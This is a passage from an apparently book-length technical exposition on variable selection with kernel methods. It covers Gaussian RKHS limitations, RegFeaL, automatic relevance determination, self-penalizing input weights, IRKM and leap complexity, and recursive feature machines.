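Follain and Bach (2023), in *Nonparametric Linear Feature Learning in Regression Through Regularisation*, raise a more basic objection to derivative penalties in an RKHS. They argue that an RKHS is the wrong space for selecting variables because functions of a single variable, such as $x_1$, "do not belong to the RKHS". The claim about single-variable functions is correct for the Gaussian kernel, but not for every kernel.

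The last row of the table suggests why. Every term of a fitted Gaussian-kernel predictor approaches zero as the number of letters grows, so with enough letters the forecast is always close to 0 mm. A predictor that ignored the number of letters would give the same forecast however many there were, so it would have to forecast 0 mm for every day.

The same is true of every function in the space. The proof uses a result from Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2006), in *An explicit description of the reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. With two inputs, each function in the Gaussian space has the form

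$$f(x_1,x_2)=\sum_{m,n\ge 0} b_{mn}\,e_m(x_1)\,e_n(x_2), \qquad e_n(t)=\sqrt{\frac{2^n}{\gamma^{2n}\,n!}}\;t^n e^{-t^2/\gamma^2},$$

and its squared norm is $\sum b_{mn}^2$, which must be finite.

With one input, the constant 1 would have to equal $\sum_n b_n e_n(t)$ for some coefficients $b_n$. Multiplying both sides by $e^{t^2/\gamma^2}$ and matching powers of $t$ determines these coefficients. The odd-numbered coefficients are zero, and the squares of the even-numbered ones are $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac38, \tfrac5{16}$ and so on. The sum of these squares is infinite, so the space contains no constant except zero.

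Suppose a function $f$ of two inputs ignores $x_2$. For fixed $x_1$, $f$ is a function of $x_2$ alone, with coefficients $c_n=\sum_m b_{mn}e_m(x_1)$. Because $\sum_m e_m(x_1)^2=k(x_1,x_1)=1$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\sum_n c_n^2\le\sum b_{mn}^2$, so this function belongs to the one-input Gaussian space. It is also constant, so it must be zero. This holds for every $x_1$, so $f$ is zero everywhere.

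Limiting the inputs to a realistic range does not help, because the argument works on any interval. Steinwart and colleagues prove a related result, that a function in the space is zero everywhere if it is constant on even one open patch. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) extends the absence of constants and other polynomials to a much larger class of kernels. An input with finitely many possible values is an exception, because a Gaussian-kernel function can take exactly the same value at "yes" and "no" even though it varies over the meaningless numbers between them.

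This is an awkward consequence of analyticity, which earlier ruled out functions that change only in a gap in the data. Karvonen and Oates (2026) stress in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* that a Gaussian-kernel function is determined by its values near any one point. It therefore can't be flat in letters over one region and steep elsewhere. A nonzero function can't be flat in letters everywhere either, so its slope in letters is nonzero at almost every point. If the data fill some region, its population derivative norm is never exactly zero.

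A Gaussian-kernel predictor that drops an input can therefore have only effective sparsity, not exact sparsity. Its output still changes with the input, but too little to matter. This is possible because functions in the RKHS can approximate a constant over any bounded range, but a closer approximation requires a larger norm. With $\gamma=1$, the bump $e^{-t^2/s^2}$ has squared norm $s^2/\sqrt{2s^2-1}$. For $s=1$ this is 1, and the bump falls by 63% between $t=0$ and $t=1$. For $s=10$ the bump falls by only 1%, but its squared norm is 7.1. Penalizing the RKHS norm therefore partly discourages ignoring an input.

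### Kernels that can ignore an input

The polynomial kernel $(x^\top x'+c)^p$ avoids the problem when $c$ is positive. With $p=2$ it expands to

$$(x^\top x')^2+2c\,x^\top x'+c^2,$$

and the three parts contribute the quadratic terms, the linear terms and the constants. The space contains every polynomial of degree at most $p$, including those that leave out $x_2$. Without the constant $c$, as *Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2012) recounts, it contains only polynomials whose terms all have degree exactly $p$. For $p=2$ it would include $x_1^2$ but not $x_1$.

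Even with $c$ positive, the slope in an input may be zero at every training point but not elsewhere. That slope is a polynomial of degree $p-1$, and there must be enough training points to determine it. With 40 inputs and $p=2$ it has 41 coefficients, so 41 points in general position are enough, but with 20 inputs and $p=4$ it has 1,771 coefficients. Rosasco and colleagues used the second setting, with 40 to 120 training points, to study $\nu$, the weight of the RKHS norm. Zero slopes at so few points could not guarantee that the fitted polynomial ignored an input.

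Adding a constant to the Gaussian kernel is less useful. *Determinantal Point Processes Implicitly Regularize Semi-parametric Regression Problems* (2020) treats the intercept in some Gaussian-kernel methods as a separate part of the model, because constants lie outside the RKHS. Replacing $k$ with $k+1$ instead adds constants to the space, as *Compressed Empirical Measures (in finite dimensions)* (2022) explains. Either way, the only new predictors that ignore letters are constants, which also ignore the barometer. Adding a linear kernel, which *Adaptive Learning in Cartesian Product of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2014) discusses, allows straight lines in $x_1$ but still no curved function of $x_1$ alone.

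What does work is to add 1 to each input's own kernel before multiplying them:

$$(1+k_1)(1+k_2)=1+k_1+k_2+k_1k_2.$$

The term $k_1$ brings in functions of the first input alone.

Another option is a less smooth kernel. Karvonen and Oates argue that the Gaussian kernel should never be a default, mainly because it gives unrealistically small uncertainty far from the data and causes numerical trouble. They suggest Matérn kernels, which are only finitely smooth. On a bounded region, the Matérn space contains every sufficiently smooth function, including functions of $x_1$ alone, so the objection from Follain and Bach does not apply there. However, such functions can again be flat wherever there are data and change in the gaps. All of these changes to the kernel ensure that the space contains an exactly sparse function, but none makes a derivative penalty produce one.

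### What the RKHS norm controls away from the data

Rosasco and colleagues ran a small experiment to show why their penalty needs the RKHS norm. The first input was uniform on $[-1,1]$, the second was normal with mean zero and variance 0.05, and the outcome was $x_1^2$ plus noise with variance 0.1. They used 20 points for training and another 20 to choose the penalty strength. With $\nu=0$ the method selected both inputs, and with $\nu=10$ it selected only $x_1$. Both predictors were accurate where the data lay.

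They attribute this to the data lying close to the line $x_2=0$. Without the RKHS norm, the objective doesn't penalize the function for varying away from that line. The example uses a single toy data set and two values of $\nu$, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters. The second input had a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.58 for the first, so it varied more than "close to the line" may suggest.

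How far the norm's control reaches follows from the fact that values and slopes are both inner products with $f$. Suppose the slope in letters is zero at a training point, and we move a distance $\delta$ from that point in the direction of letters. Among all functions with norm $\|f\|$, the largest possible change in the prediction is

$$\|f\|\sqrt{2-2\kappa-2t^2\kappa^2}, \qquad t=\delta/\gamma,\quad \kappa=e^{-t^2}.$$

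The constrained weather model has a norm of 2.48, so its forecast can change by at most 0.04 mm at a tenth of a letter from a training day. The limit rises to 0.92 mm at half a letter and 2.5 mm at a whole letter, which is more than the rain on any of the three days. The actual changes are smaller, but zero slopes and a modest norm together guarantee a small change only within a fraction of a bandwidth.

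With more data, this local control covers more of the region where data occur. Rosasco and colleagues prove that the penalty computed from the sample approaches the population penalty uniformly over all functions whose RKHS norm is below a fixed limit. For such a function, if the slope along a dropped input is zero at many training points, it will be small on average at new points from the same source. This guarantees little for rare or new combinations of inputs, such as a steady barometer with a letter in the weather data.

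Gregorová and colleagues allow $\nu=0$ in NVSD, but the toy experiment is another reason to keep it positive.

### The refit is a different predictor

The usual procedure avoids most of these difficulties by discarding the predictor that made the selection. The refitted model in DENOVAS uses the same type of kernel, but measures distance only in the selected inputs:

$$k_S(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_S-x'_S\|^2}{\gamma^2}\right).$$

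Here $x_S$ is the data point with the dropped inputs deleted. In the weather example, the refit on the barometer alone predicts 0.07 mm for every steady day and 1.89 mm for every falling day. Three letters no longer change the prediction, because the formula does not take them as input.

The refit also depends on every continuous input on its list, though perhaps only slightly, because a nonzero Gaussian-kernel predictor always varies with each continuous input to its kernel. If all the listed inputs are continuous, the list is exactly the set of inputs the refit depends on.

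If the inputs were chosen at random and the predictor refitted on them, the list would describe the refitted predictor just as exactly, so this accuracy is not evidence that the selection was good.

The table separates what holds for each predictor when both use a Gaussian kernel.

| Claim | Predictor that made the selection | Refitted predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped inputs have zero slope at the training points | Yes, in the exact solution | Yes |
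| Dropped inputs never affect the prediction | No, for continuous inputs | Yes |
| It minimises the objective with the derivative penalty | Yes | No |
| The DENOVAS convergence proofs apply to it | Yes | No |
| The prediction errors in the DENOVAS paper describe it | No | Yes |

Quoting the first predictor's derivative norms beside the second's accuracy therefore describes two different functions. Reporting how sensitive the deployed predictor is to each kept input requires computing the norms again after the refit.

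### Independence as a pattern of zero coefficients

Follain and Bach's own method, RegFeaL (Regularised Feature Learning), uses a space in which a predictor can ignore an input exactly. It builds functions from Hermite polynomials, which begin

$$h_0(x)=1,\quad h_1(x)=x,\quad h_2(x)=\frac{x^2-1}{\sqrt2},\quad h_3(x)=\frac{x^3-3x}{\sqrt6}.$$

With several inputs, each basis function is a product of normalized Hermite polynomials, one per input. The product with degrees $m=(m_1,\dots,m_d)$ is $H_m(x)=h_{m_1}(x_1)\cdots h_{m_d}(x_d)$, and a predictor is a sum $f=\sum_m b_mH_m$. Because $h_0$ is the constant 1, a product with $m_a=0$ does not involve input $a$. The function $f$ therefore does not depend on input $a$ exactly when $b_m=0$ for every $m$ with $m_a>0$. For example, $x_1^2$ equals $1+\sqrt2\,h_2(x_1)$, so its coefficients on all products that involve $x_2$ are zero.

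These polynomials are orthonormal under the standard normal distribution, which makes the derivative norm under that distribution easy to compute. Its square is $\sum_m m_a b_m^2$. RegFeaL modifies this sum and, in its convex version, penalises

$$\Omega(f)=\sum_{a=1}^{d}\sqrt{\sum_m \frac{m_a\,b_m^2}{\rho^{|m|}}},$$

where $|m|$ is the total degree and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. As in DENOVAS, there is one square root per input. The difference is that each square root covers coefficients instead of slopes at training points, so if it is zero, the function ignores the input everywhere. The data themselves need not be normally distributed.

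Dividing by $\rho^{|m|}$ penalises high-degree terms more heavily, which smooths the predictor in place of the RKHS norm. With $\rho=0.5$, a coefficient of 1 gives a penalty of 1.41 on $h_1(x_1)$ and 4.90 on $h_3(x_1)$. A coefficient of 1 on $x_1x_2$ gives a penalty of 2 for each input, or 4 in total. Follain and Bach criticise DENOVAS for needing an extra setting for the RKHS norm, but they also tune two settings in their own experiments, $\rho$ and the strength of the penalty.

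RegFeaL fits the model by alternating between two steps. It solves a kernel ridge regression that penalizes terms involving unimportant inputs more heavily, then updates each input's importance from the new coefficients. It uses a random sample of the polynomials because there are too many to include them all. In practice, it replaces the square root with a smaller power, about one sixth, to shrink important inputs less. This makes the problem nonconvex, so the method may stop at a local minimum.

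Follain and Bach prove that, with high probability, the convex version's expected error exceeds the best achievable error in its space by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt n$. The constant can be enormous. For bounded inputs and $\rho=0.5$, it includes a factor of about $2^{d/2}$, which is 32 with 10 inputs and about a million with 40. It also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the squared length of the input vector. Follain and Bach acknowledge that the method does not overcome the curse of dimensionality. The theorem does not account for the random sampling of polynomials, and it bounds only prediction error, so it does not guarantee that the selected inputs are correct.

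In the variable-selection experiment, the outcome was $\sin(2x_1)+\sin(2x_2)$ plus noise, with either 10 or 40 inputs in total. The best possible $R^2$ (the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains) was about 0.79 because of the noise. RegFeaL performed well in both cases without needing many samples, while kernel ridge regression with a Hermite kernel failed with 40 inputs. MAVE, an established method that estimates a few informative directions in the data, needed more samples than RegFeaL, especially with 40 inputs. Part of RegFeaL's advantage over MAVE came from the set-up, because only RegFeaL used the information that the answer was a subset of the original inputs. The comparison did not include DENOVAS or NVSD, so it doesn't show whether exact independence in the function space leads to better selection than a derivative penalty followed by a refit.

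The RegFeaL experiment also used a cut-off and a refit, even though the method's function space allows exact zeros. The importance scores start at $1/d$ for each input and add up to 1, and Follain and Bach kept the inputs whose scores ended at $1/d$ or above. They then trained a different kind of model, multivariate adaptive regression splines, on those inputs and reported that model's accuracy.

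RegFeaL can also rotate the data and look for a few useful combinations of inputs. With 10 inputs it matched MAVE on a rotated version of the sine problem, but with 40 it needed far more samples to find the right combinations. Follain and Bach attribute this to approximating a sine with polynomials. A predictor that uses only two such combinations can still depend on all 40 original inputs, since each combination may include all of them.

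## Learning a weight for each input

RegFeaL lets a predictor ignore an input exactly by changing the space of functions. Another option is to keep the kernel and rescale the data. Each input gets a learned weight that multiplies it before the kernel compares two points, as in the random-features method SRFF. With weights $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_d$, the squared distance in the Gaussian kernel becomes

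$$\sum_{a=1}^{d} \beta_a^2\,(x_a-x'_a)^2.$$

These weights are unrelated to the coefficients $\beta_{ai}$ in DENOVAS. A weight of zero removes the input everywhere, just as refitting without it does, even with the Gaussian kernel. The hard part is finding a fitting procedure that sets the right weights to zero.

### Automatic relevance determination

For Gaussian processes, the default method of this kind is automatic relevance determination (ARD). Cai recounts that David MacKay devised it for neural networks and won a 1993 energy-forecasting competition with it, in a field of roughly 150. The Gaussian-process version gives each input its own lengthscale $\ell_a$:

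$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2\exp\left(-\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{d}\frac{(x_a-x'_a)^2}{\ell_a^2}\right).$$

The factor $\sigma_f^2$ sets the overall size of the function. A long lengthscale corresponds to a small weight on its input, and an infinite lengthscale would remove the input.

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random, with $k(x,x')$ as the covariance between its values at two points. The outcomes then follow a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix $K_y = K+\sigma^2 I$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. ARD chooses the lengthscales that make the observed outcomes most probable, which means maximising the log marginal likelihood

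$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12\,y^\top K_y^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log|K_y|-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi.$$

The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises flexibility. The penalty arises because a model's probabilities over all possible data sets must add up to 1, so a model that could produce many different data sets has less probability for each. The user doesn't have to choose the strength of this penalty, as they do with $\tau$ in DENOVAS.

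The three-day weather model shows the effect. Its forecasts are also the average predictions of a Gaussian process with noise variance 0.1. The table compares two weights on letters, holding everything else fixed and leaving out the constant.

| Weight on letters | Fit term | Flexibility term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.966 | −0.024 | −2.990 |
| 0 | −2.158 | 0.795 | −1.363 |

The observed rain is about five times as probable under the model without letters. A model that uses letters also assigns probability to different amounts of rain on days B and C, so it assigns less to the equal amounts that fell.

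Cai's example has 120 observations and two inputs, of which only $x_1$ affects the outcome. ARD gave $x_1$ a lengthscale of about 1.7 and $x_2$ one of about 140. A difference of 1 in $x_1$ therefore lowers the similarity of two points by 16%, while the same difference in $x_2$ lowers it by 0.003%, and the predictions barely changed with $x_2$.

ARD gives only effective sparsity, because the fitted function is not exactly flat along the irrelevant inputs. In the weather model, the marginal likelihood keeps rising as the lengthscale for letters grows, but the slope shrinks roughly as $1/\ell^3$, so an optimiser stops at a large finite value. ARD thus produces a ranking, and the user has to decide where to cut it. Cai describes several rules, including a fixed cut-off and a cut at the largest gap between the sorted values of $1/\ell_a$. A more defensible rule adds an artificial input known to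 be irrelevant and keeps only the inputs whose $1/\ell_a$ is clearly larger than that of the artificial one, which shows how large $1/\ell_a$ can get from noise alone in this dataset.

The marginal likelihood can also have several local maxima, each with a different pattern of long and short lengthscales. Two people who fit the same model from different starting values may therefore identify different inputs as relevant. As a precaution, practitioners usually run the optimiser from several starting values and keep the fit with the highest marginal likelihood.

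### A long lengthscale can mean a straight line

A lengthscale reflects how quickly the function bends as well as whether it depends on the input. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection Predictive Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, devised a test that separates the two, and Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis*, extended it. The outcome is a sum of eight sine functions, one per input, plus noise with standard deviation 0.3:

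$$y=\sum_{j=1}^{8}A_j\sin(\phi_jx_j)+\varepsilon.$$

Each input is uniform on $[-1,1]$. The frequencies $\phi_j$ run from $\pi/10$, where the sine is almost a straight line, to $\pi$, where it completes a full cycle. The amplitudes $A_j$ give every term a variance of 1, so all eight inputs are equally predictive.

Averaged over 200 data sets of 300 points, ARD's relevance scores rose with the frequency and were close to zero for half of the inputs. A user who dropped those four inputs would lose half of the variance that the inputs explain. Their scores are low because a function with a very long lengthscale can still contain a steep straight line if $\sigma_f$ is large enough. Paananen and colleagues add that the data determine the ratio of a lengthscale to $\sigma_f$ well, but not the lengthscale itself, which makes the scores vary more from sample to sample.

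The derivative norm has a milder form of the same bias. For these functions, it is 1.72 for the straightest input and 3.14 for the most curved. Paananen and colleagues proposed two alternatives to ARD. One shifts an input slightly at each training point and measures how much the predictive distribution changes, which amounts to dividing a slope by the predictive uncertainty. The other measures how much the average prediction varies as the input moves over its likely range. Both still favoured the curved inputs somewhat when the inputs were uniformly distributed, but gave almost equal scores when they were normally distributed.

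Piironen and Vehtari removed each input in turn, measured how far the predictions moved, and obtained equal scores. So in Cai's example, the nearly flat predictions along $x_2$ are better evidence that $x_2$ is irrelevant than the lengthscale of 140.

### Exact zeros without a lasso penalty

Ruan, Liu and Jordan (2025), in *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning*, study input weights in kernel ridge regression. Their predictor has the form $f(\beta\circ x)$, where $\beta\circ x=(\beta_1x_1,\dots,\beta_dx_d)$, and they look for the weights that minimise

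$$J(\beta)=\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Y-f(\beta\circ X)\right)^2\right]+\lambda\|f\|^2.$$

For any fixed $\beta$, the inner problem is ordinary kernel ridge regression on rescaled data. There is no penalty on $\beta$, so there is no obvious reason for any of its entries to be exactly zero.

Zeros often appear anyway, and Jordan, Liu and Ruan (2021), in *On the Self-Penalization Phenomenon in Feature Selection*, explain why. The mechanism is easiest to see in a simpler objective that they also analyse, for classification with equally common labels $Y=\pm1$. It uses the Laplace kernel, which adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones:

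$$F(\beta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[YY'\exp\left(-\sum_{a=1}^{d}\beta_a|X_a-X'_a|\right)\right],\qquad \beta_a\ge0.$$

Here $(X',Y')$ is an independent second draw. The objective is low when points with the same label are similar and points with different labels are not. Suppose the label depends only on $X_1$, and $X_2$ is independent noise. Then $F$ splits into a product:

$$F(\beta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[YY'e^{-\beta_1|X_1-X'_1|}\right]\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta_2|X_2-X'_2|}\right].$$

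Once $\beta_1$ is above zero, the first expectation is positive. The second equals 1 at $\beta_2=0$ and initially falls at a rate of $\mathbb{E}|X_2-X'_2|$, which is $2/3$ if $X_2$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$. Any weight on the noise input therefore raises $F$ immediately, as a lasso penalty would, because the noise makes all points look less alike and obscures the pattern that $X_1$ reveals. The rate of increase at $\beta_2=0$ is well above zero, so small sampling errors don't reverse it.

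The strength of this built-in penalty depends on the signal. If no input predicted the label, the first expectation would be zero and nothing would push $\beta_2$ down.

Whether a weight reaches exactly zero also depends on how it enters the kernel. When $\beta_a$ multiplies the input inside a Gaussian kernel, the kernel contains $\beta_a^2$, so a small weight on a noise input increases the loss only in proportion to its square. Gradient steps then shrink the weight without bringing it to zero, much as ARD stops at a finite lengthscale. Jordan and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the squared difference by the weight itself, and they then observe exact zeros with the Gaussian kernel too.

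The result has two proven versions, both for gradient descent with very small steps. For the classification objective, the weights must all start above zero. After a finite time, the selected set contains at least one signal input and no noise inputs, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows. For kernel ridge regression, the proof requires a Laplace-type kernel, a start at $\beta=0$, a small $\lambda$ and at least one input with a main effect. The failure probability in this version is at most $e^{-cn\lambda^8}$ for some unknown constant $c$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the factor $\lambda^8$ is $10^{-8}$, so the theorem guarantees little for samples of ordinary size. The paper's simulations suggest that zeros appear under weaker conditions.

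In these theorems, a noise input must be independent of all the signal inputs taken together. An irrelevant input that is correlated with a relevant one counts as signal, and the theorems do not rule out keeping it. However, Jordan and colleagues found it hard to construct an example where this happens.

### Which inputs get a nonzero weight

The method must keep the relevant inputs as well as drop the noise. In *Taming Nonconvexity in Kernel Feature Selection*, Ruan, Liu and Jordan (2021) proved guarantees for gradient descent that starts with all the weights at zero. Their 2025 paper adds guarantees for the best possible weights and for stationary points, where no small change in the weights lowers the objective to first order. The results below all assume that the relevant inputs are independent of the irrelevant ones.

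| Where the search ends | Kernel | Further assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global minimum (2025) | Laplace or Gaussian | Small $\lambda$ | Exactly the relevant inputs have nonzero weights |
| Stationary point with some predictive power (2025) | Laplace or Gaussian | Irrelevant inputs are jointly normal | No irrelevant input has a nonzero weight |
| Gradient descent from zero (2021) | Laplace or Gaussian | Bounded moments | No irrelevant input has a nonzero weight |
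| Gradient descent from zero (2021) | Laplace | Relevant inputs independent of each other, small $\lambda$ | Every input with a large enough main effect has a nonzero weight |

The 2025 results also require that the irrelevant inputs vary and that a smallest sufficient set of inputs exists. Two identical barometers violate the last condition, because either one is sufficient by itself and the two sets share no input.

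The argument for the global minimum starts by supposing that some irrelevant inputs have nonzero weights. If we hold those inputs fixed, they only shift the point at which $f$ is evaluated, and shifting a function doesn't change its RKHS norm. The error with the irrelevant inputs included is an average over many such shifts, so at least one fixed shift does no worse than the average. A predictor with that shift built in doesn't need the irrelevant inputs. The argument uses independence, since otherwise the shifts could carry information about the relevant inputs.

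Ruan and colleagues show that, for normal noise at a stationary point, putting more weight on the irrelevant inputs has the same effect as adding independent noise to the data, so reducing that weight always helps. This holds for every $\lambda$, and a small $\lambda$ is needed only to keep the relevant inputs, because a strong penalty can make the best predictor drop them too.

The global-minimum result has limited practical value because the objective, like that of SRFF, is not convex. The results on gradient descent are closer to what software does. In 2021, Ruan and colleagues also extended them to finite samples, provided the sample is large compared with the logarithm of the number of inputs, which is about 7 for 1,000 inputs and only 14 for a million. The 2025 results apply to the whole population and don't establish how large a sample is needed.

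### A parabola at zero weight

The last row of the table excludes the Gaussian kernel, and a parabola shows why. Let $X$ be standard normal and $Y=X^2-1$, which is $X^2$ with its mean subtracted. The input determines the outcome completely, but $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=\mathbb{E}[X^3]-\mathbb{E}[X]=0$.

At $\beta=0$ the predictor is zero everywhere, and the first effect of raising the weight depends on how the kernel changes. With the Laplace kernel, $e^{-\beta|X-X'|}\approx1-\beta|X-X'|$, and the slope of the objective is

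$$\frac{dJ}{d\beta}\bigg|_{\beta=0}=\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[YY'\,|X-X'|\right]=-\frac{1}{2\sqrt\pi\,\lambda}\approx-\frac{0.28}{\lambda}.$$

The slope is negative, so gradient descent raises the weight and selects the input. Ruan and colleagues prove that this slope is negative whenever $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ varies with $X$ in any way.

With the Gaussian kernel, the squared difference takes the place of the absolute difference:

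$$\mathbb{E}\left[YY'(X-X')^2\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[YY'\left(X^2-2XX'+X'^2\right)\right]=-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)^2=0.$$

The two square terms vanish because each leaves an outcome with mean zero multiplied by something independent of it. Only the covariance remains, so the Gaussian kernel responds at this point only to the linear part of an effect. (If the weight multiplies the input, as in the 2025 paper, the first derivative is zero for every outcome, and the covariance first appears in the second-order term.)

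The Gaussian kernel can represent a parabola, but a search that starts at a weight of zero has no gradient to follow. The objective falls as the weight $\beta$ increases from zero, but only in proportion to $\beta^4$ when the weight multiplies the input. A lasso penalty on the weights makes this worse by turning $\beta=0$ into a strict local minimum, so the objective rises near zero whether or not there is any signal.

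The problem can also arise where some weights are nonzero. Ruan and colleagues prove that, in an additive model with independent inputs, the training objective with a Gaussian kernel has a stationary point where a given input has zero weight if that input's effect is uncorrelated with both the input and its square. For a standard normal input, $x^3-3x$ is such an effect.

Practitioners commonly start ARD with each lengthscale near the typical distance between data points, which avoids the trap at zero. The Laplace kernel is also more sensitive to some shapes than others. Its slope at zero is $-0.56/\lambda$ for a linear outcome with variance 1, but $-0.14/\lambda$ for a parabola scaled to the same variance. The 2021 guarantee covers only effects above a threshold that depends on $\lambda$, so a curved effect may fall below it even if an equally predictive linear effect exceeds it.

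### Interactions that stay hidden

An input with no main effect is invisible at $\beta=0$ even to the Laplace kernel. The two coin flips from earlier make this concrete. Code each flip as $+1$ or $-1$ and let $Y=X_1X_2$, so that the outcome depends on whether the flips differ. The classification objective then has a closed form:

$$F(\beta)=-\tfrac14\left(1-e^{-2\beta_1}\right)\left(1-e^{-2\beta_2}\right).$$

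At $\beta_1=0$, the objective's slope in $\beta_1$ is $-\tfrac12(1-e^{-2\beta_2})$. If the second flip also has weight zero, the slope is zero and doesn't distinguish the first flip from pure noise. If the second flip has weight 1, the slope is $-0.43$, so gradient descent immediately increases $\beta_1$. The same holds with the flips swapped, so gradient descent can detect either flip only when the other has a nonzero weight.

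Ruan and colleagues proved a general version for the Laplace kernel in 2025. They showed that if the relevant inputs are independent of each other, an input has a nonzero weight at any stationary point where its interaction partners have large enough weights.

The choice of starting point therefore involves a trade-off. Starting the weights at zero keeps irrelevant inputs out along the whole path, but it misses interactions between inputs that have no main effects. Starting every weight above zero avoids this problem, and the guarantee for the classification objective, which uses such a start, doesn't require main effects.

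Interactions are easier to find when one of the inputs also has a main effect. In $x_1+x_1x_2$, for example, $x_1$ can be detected on its own, and $x_2$ can be detected once $x_1$ has a positive weight. The 2021 paper uses this in an algorithm that runs gradient descent in rounds, holding the inputs already found at a fixed positive weight. Under suitable conditions, the algorithm recovers whole chains of such interactions.

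### Derivative norms as the next weights

The derivative penalty and input weights look like competing approaches, but the derivative norms of one fitted predictor can serve as the weights for the next. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, built an algorithm on this idea, called IRKM:

1. Start with a weight $w_a=1$ for every input.
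2. Draw fresh data and fit kernel ridge regression with the kernel $k(\sqrt w\circ x,\sqrt w\circ x')$.
3. Set each new weight to $w_a=\epsilon+\|\partial_af\|_n^2$, the squared derivative norm plus a small constant.
4. Rescale the weights so that they average 1, and go back to step 2.

Inputs with steep slopes therefore count for more in the next round's distances, and those with shallow slopes count for less. The constant $\epsilon$ keeps every weight above zero, because a weight of zero would be permanent. A predictor that ignores an input has zero slope in it, so the input's next weight would also be zero, even if the inputs it interacts with were found later. Since no weight reaches zero, IRKM, like ARD, gives only effective sparsity.

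Zhu and colleagues tested IRKM on the function

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_1x_2x_3$$

with 200 inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and noise with standard deviation 0.1. Ordinary kernel ridge regression does badly here. According to the theory, it learns the terms of degree $p$ only once the sample is larger than about $d^p$. For the cubic term that means $200^3$, or eight million points. With fewer, its mean squared error stays near 1, the variance of the term it misses.

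Its derivative norms can show which inputs matter much sooner, while its predictions are still poor. They picked out the three relevant inputs with $d^{0.6}$ points (about 24). All three inputs appear in the linear part of the function, which kernel ridge regression can detect long before it learns the whole function.

After one reweighting, IRKM had a lower test error than both ordinary kernel ridge regression and the neural networks in the comparison, even though Zhu and colleagues reported the networks' best test error over several widths, depths and learning rates. Further rounds reduced IRKM's error again, and the researchers say they do not fully understand why.

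In this test, fast oscillations cannot give an unimportant input a large derivative norm, as they do for $x_2$ in the earlier example $x_1+0.1\sin(50x_2)$. With inputs of $\pm1$, every function is a sum of products of inputs, which cannot oscillate. The squared derivative norm of the true function then equals the variance that involves the input, which is the numerator of its total Sobol' index. For $x_1$ this is 2 out of a total variance of 4. With continuous inputs, IRKM could give a large weight to an input whose only effect is a small, fast oscillation.

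### Leap complexity

IRKM can also find inputs that have no main effect, if the function introduces them gradually. Consider

$$x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4.$$

The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ have main effects, but $x_3$ and $x_4$ do not. Once $x_1$ and $x_2$ have large weights, IRKM can detect $x_3$, and then $x_4$. With 500 inputs and about 270 points per round, it found all four within ten rounds.

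Leap complexity measures how gradual a function is in this sense. When the function is written as a sum of products of inputs and the products are put in some order, each product may add inputs that no earlier product contained. The leap complexity is the largest number of new inputs any product adds, under the order that makes this number smallest. Zhu and colleagues prove that IRKM's prediction error tends to zero when the number of points per round grows slightly faster than $d^{\,\mathrm{Leap}-1/2}$.

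| Function | Leap complexity | Growth of sample size | Value at $d=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | $d^{0.5}$ | 14 |
| $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 1 | $d^{0.5}$ | 14 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 2 | $d^{1.5}$ | 2,828 |
| $x_1+x_2x_3x_4$ | 3 | $d^{2.5}$ | 565,685 |

The last column leaves out unknown constants, so it shows how the difficulty grows but not how much data to collect. The coin-flip function, $x_1x_2$, needs far more data than the four-term function above it, though it looks simpler. The number of relevant inputs is therefore a poor guide to difficulty when interactions lack main effects.

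The theorem assumes independent inputs of $\pm1$, a polynomial of fixed degree, few relevant inputs and fresh data in every round. Under these assumptions, kernels compare well with neural networks. According to the known guarantees, IRKM needs fewer data points than neural networks by a factor of $\sqrt d$ when the leap complexity is 1, and more by the same factor when it is higher. In the experiments, IRKM usually did better than the networks and never much worse.

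### Recursive feature machines and xRFM

IRKM is a simplified relative of the recursive feature machine (RFM), which Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues published in 2024. RFM replaces the list of weights with a full matrix, the average gradient outer product:

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

The diagonal entries of $G$ are the squared derivative norms. The other entries measure whether the slopes in two inputs tend to rise and fall together. After each fit, RFM multiplies the data by a power of $G$, usually its square root or fourth root, and fits again. It typically runs for at most ten rounds and returns the predictor with the best validation score.

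*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to large tables of data. The algorithm splits the data in half along the direction in which a preliminary predictor varies most. It repeats this until each part, or leaf, has at most about 60,000 points, then trains a separate RFM in each leaf. Training time grows almost in proportion to the number of data points, which removes the main obstacle to using kernels on large data sets.

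On TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tabular data sets, xRFM had the lowest overall error on the 100 regression tasks when compared with 31 other methods, including gradient-boosted decision trees, long the standard choice for such data, and TabPFN-v2, a large pretrained model. It came third on the 200 classification tasks. On TabArena-Lite, which has 51 data sets, it offered one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and prediction time in regression and was competitive in classification. These rankings are from 2025, and newer methods may have changed them.

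It is unclear how much of this accuracy comes from selecting inputs. For each task, xRFM tunes the type of kernel and whether to use the full matrix or only its diagonal. Only the diagonal version weights the original inputs separately.

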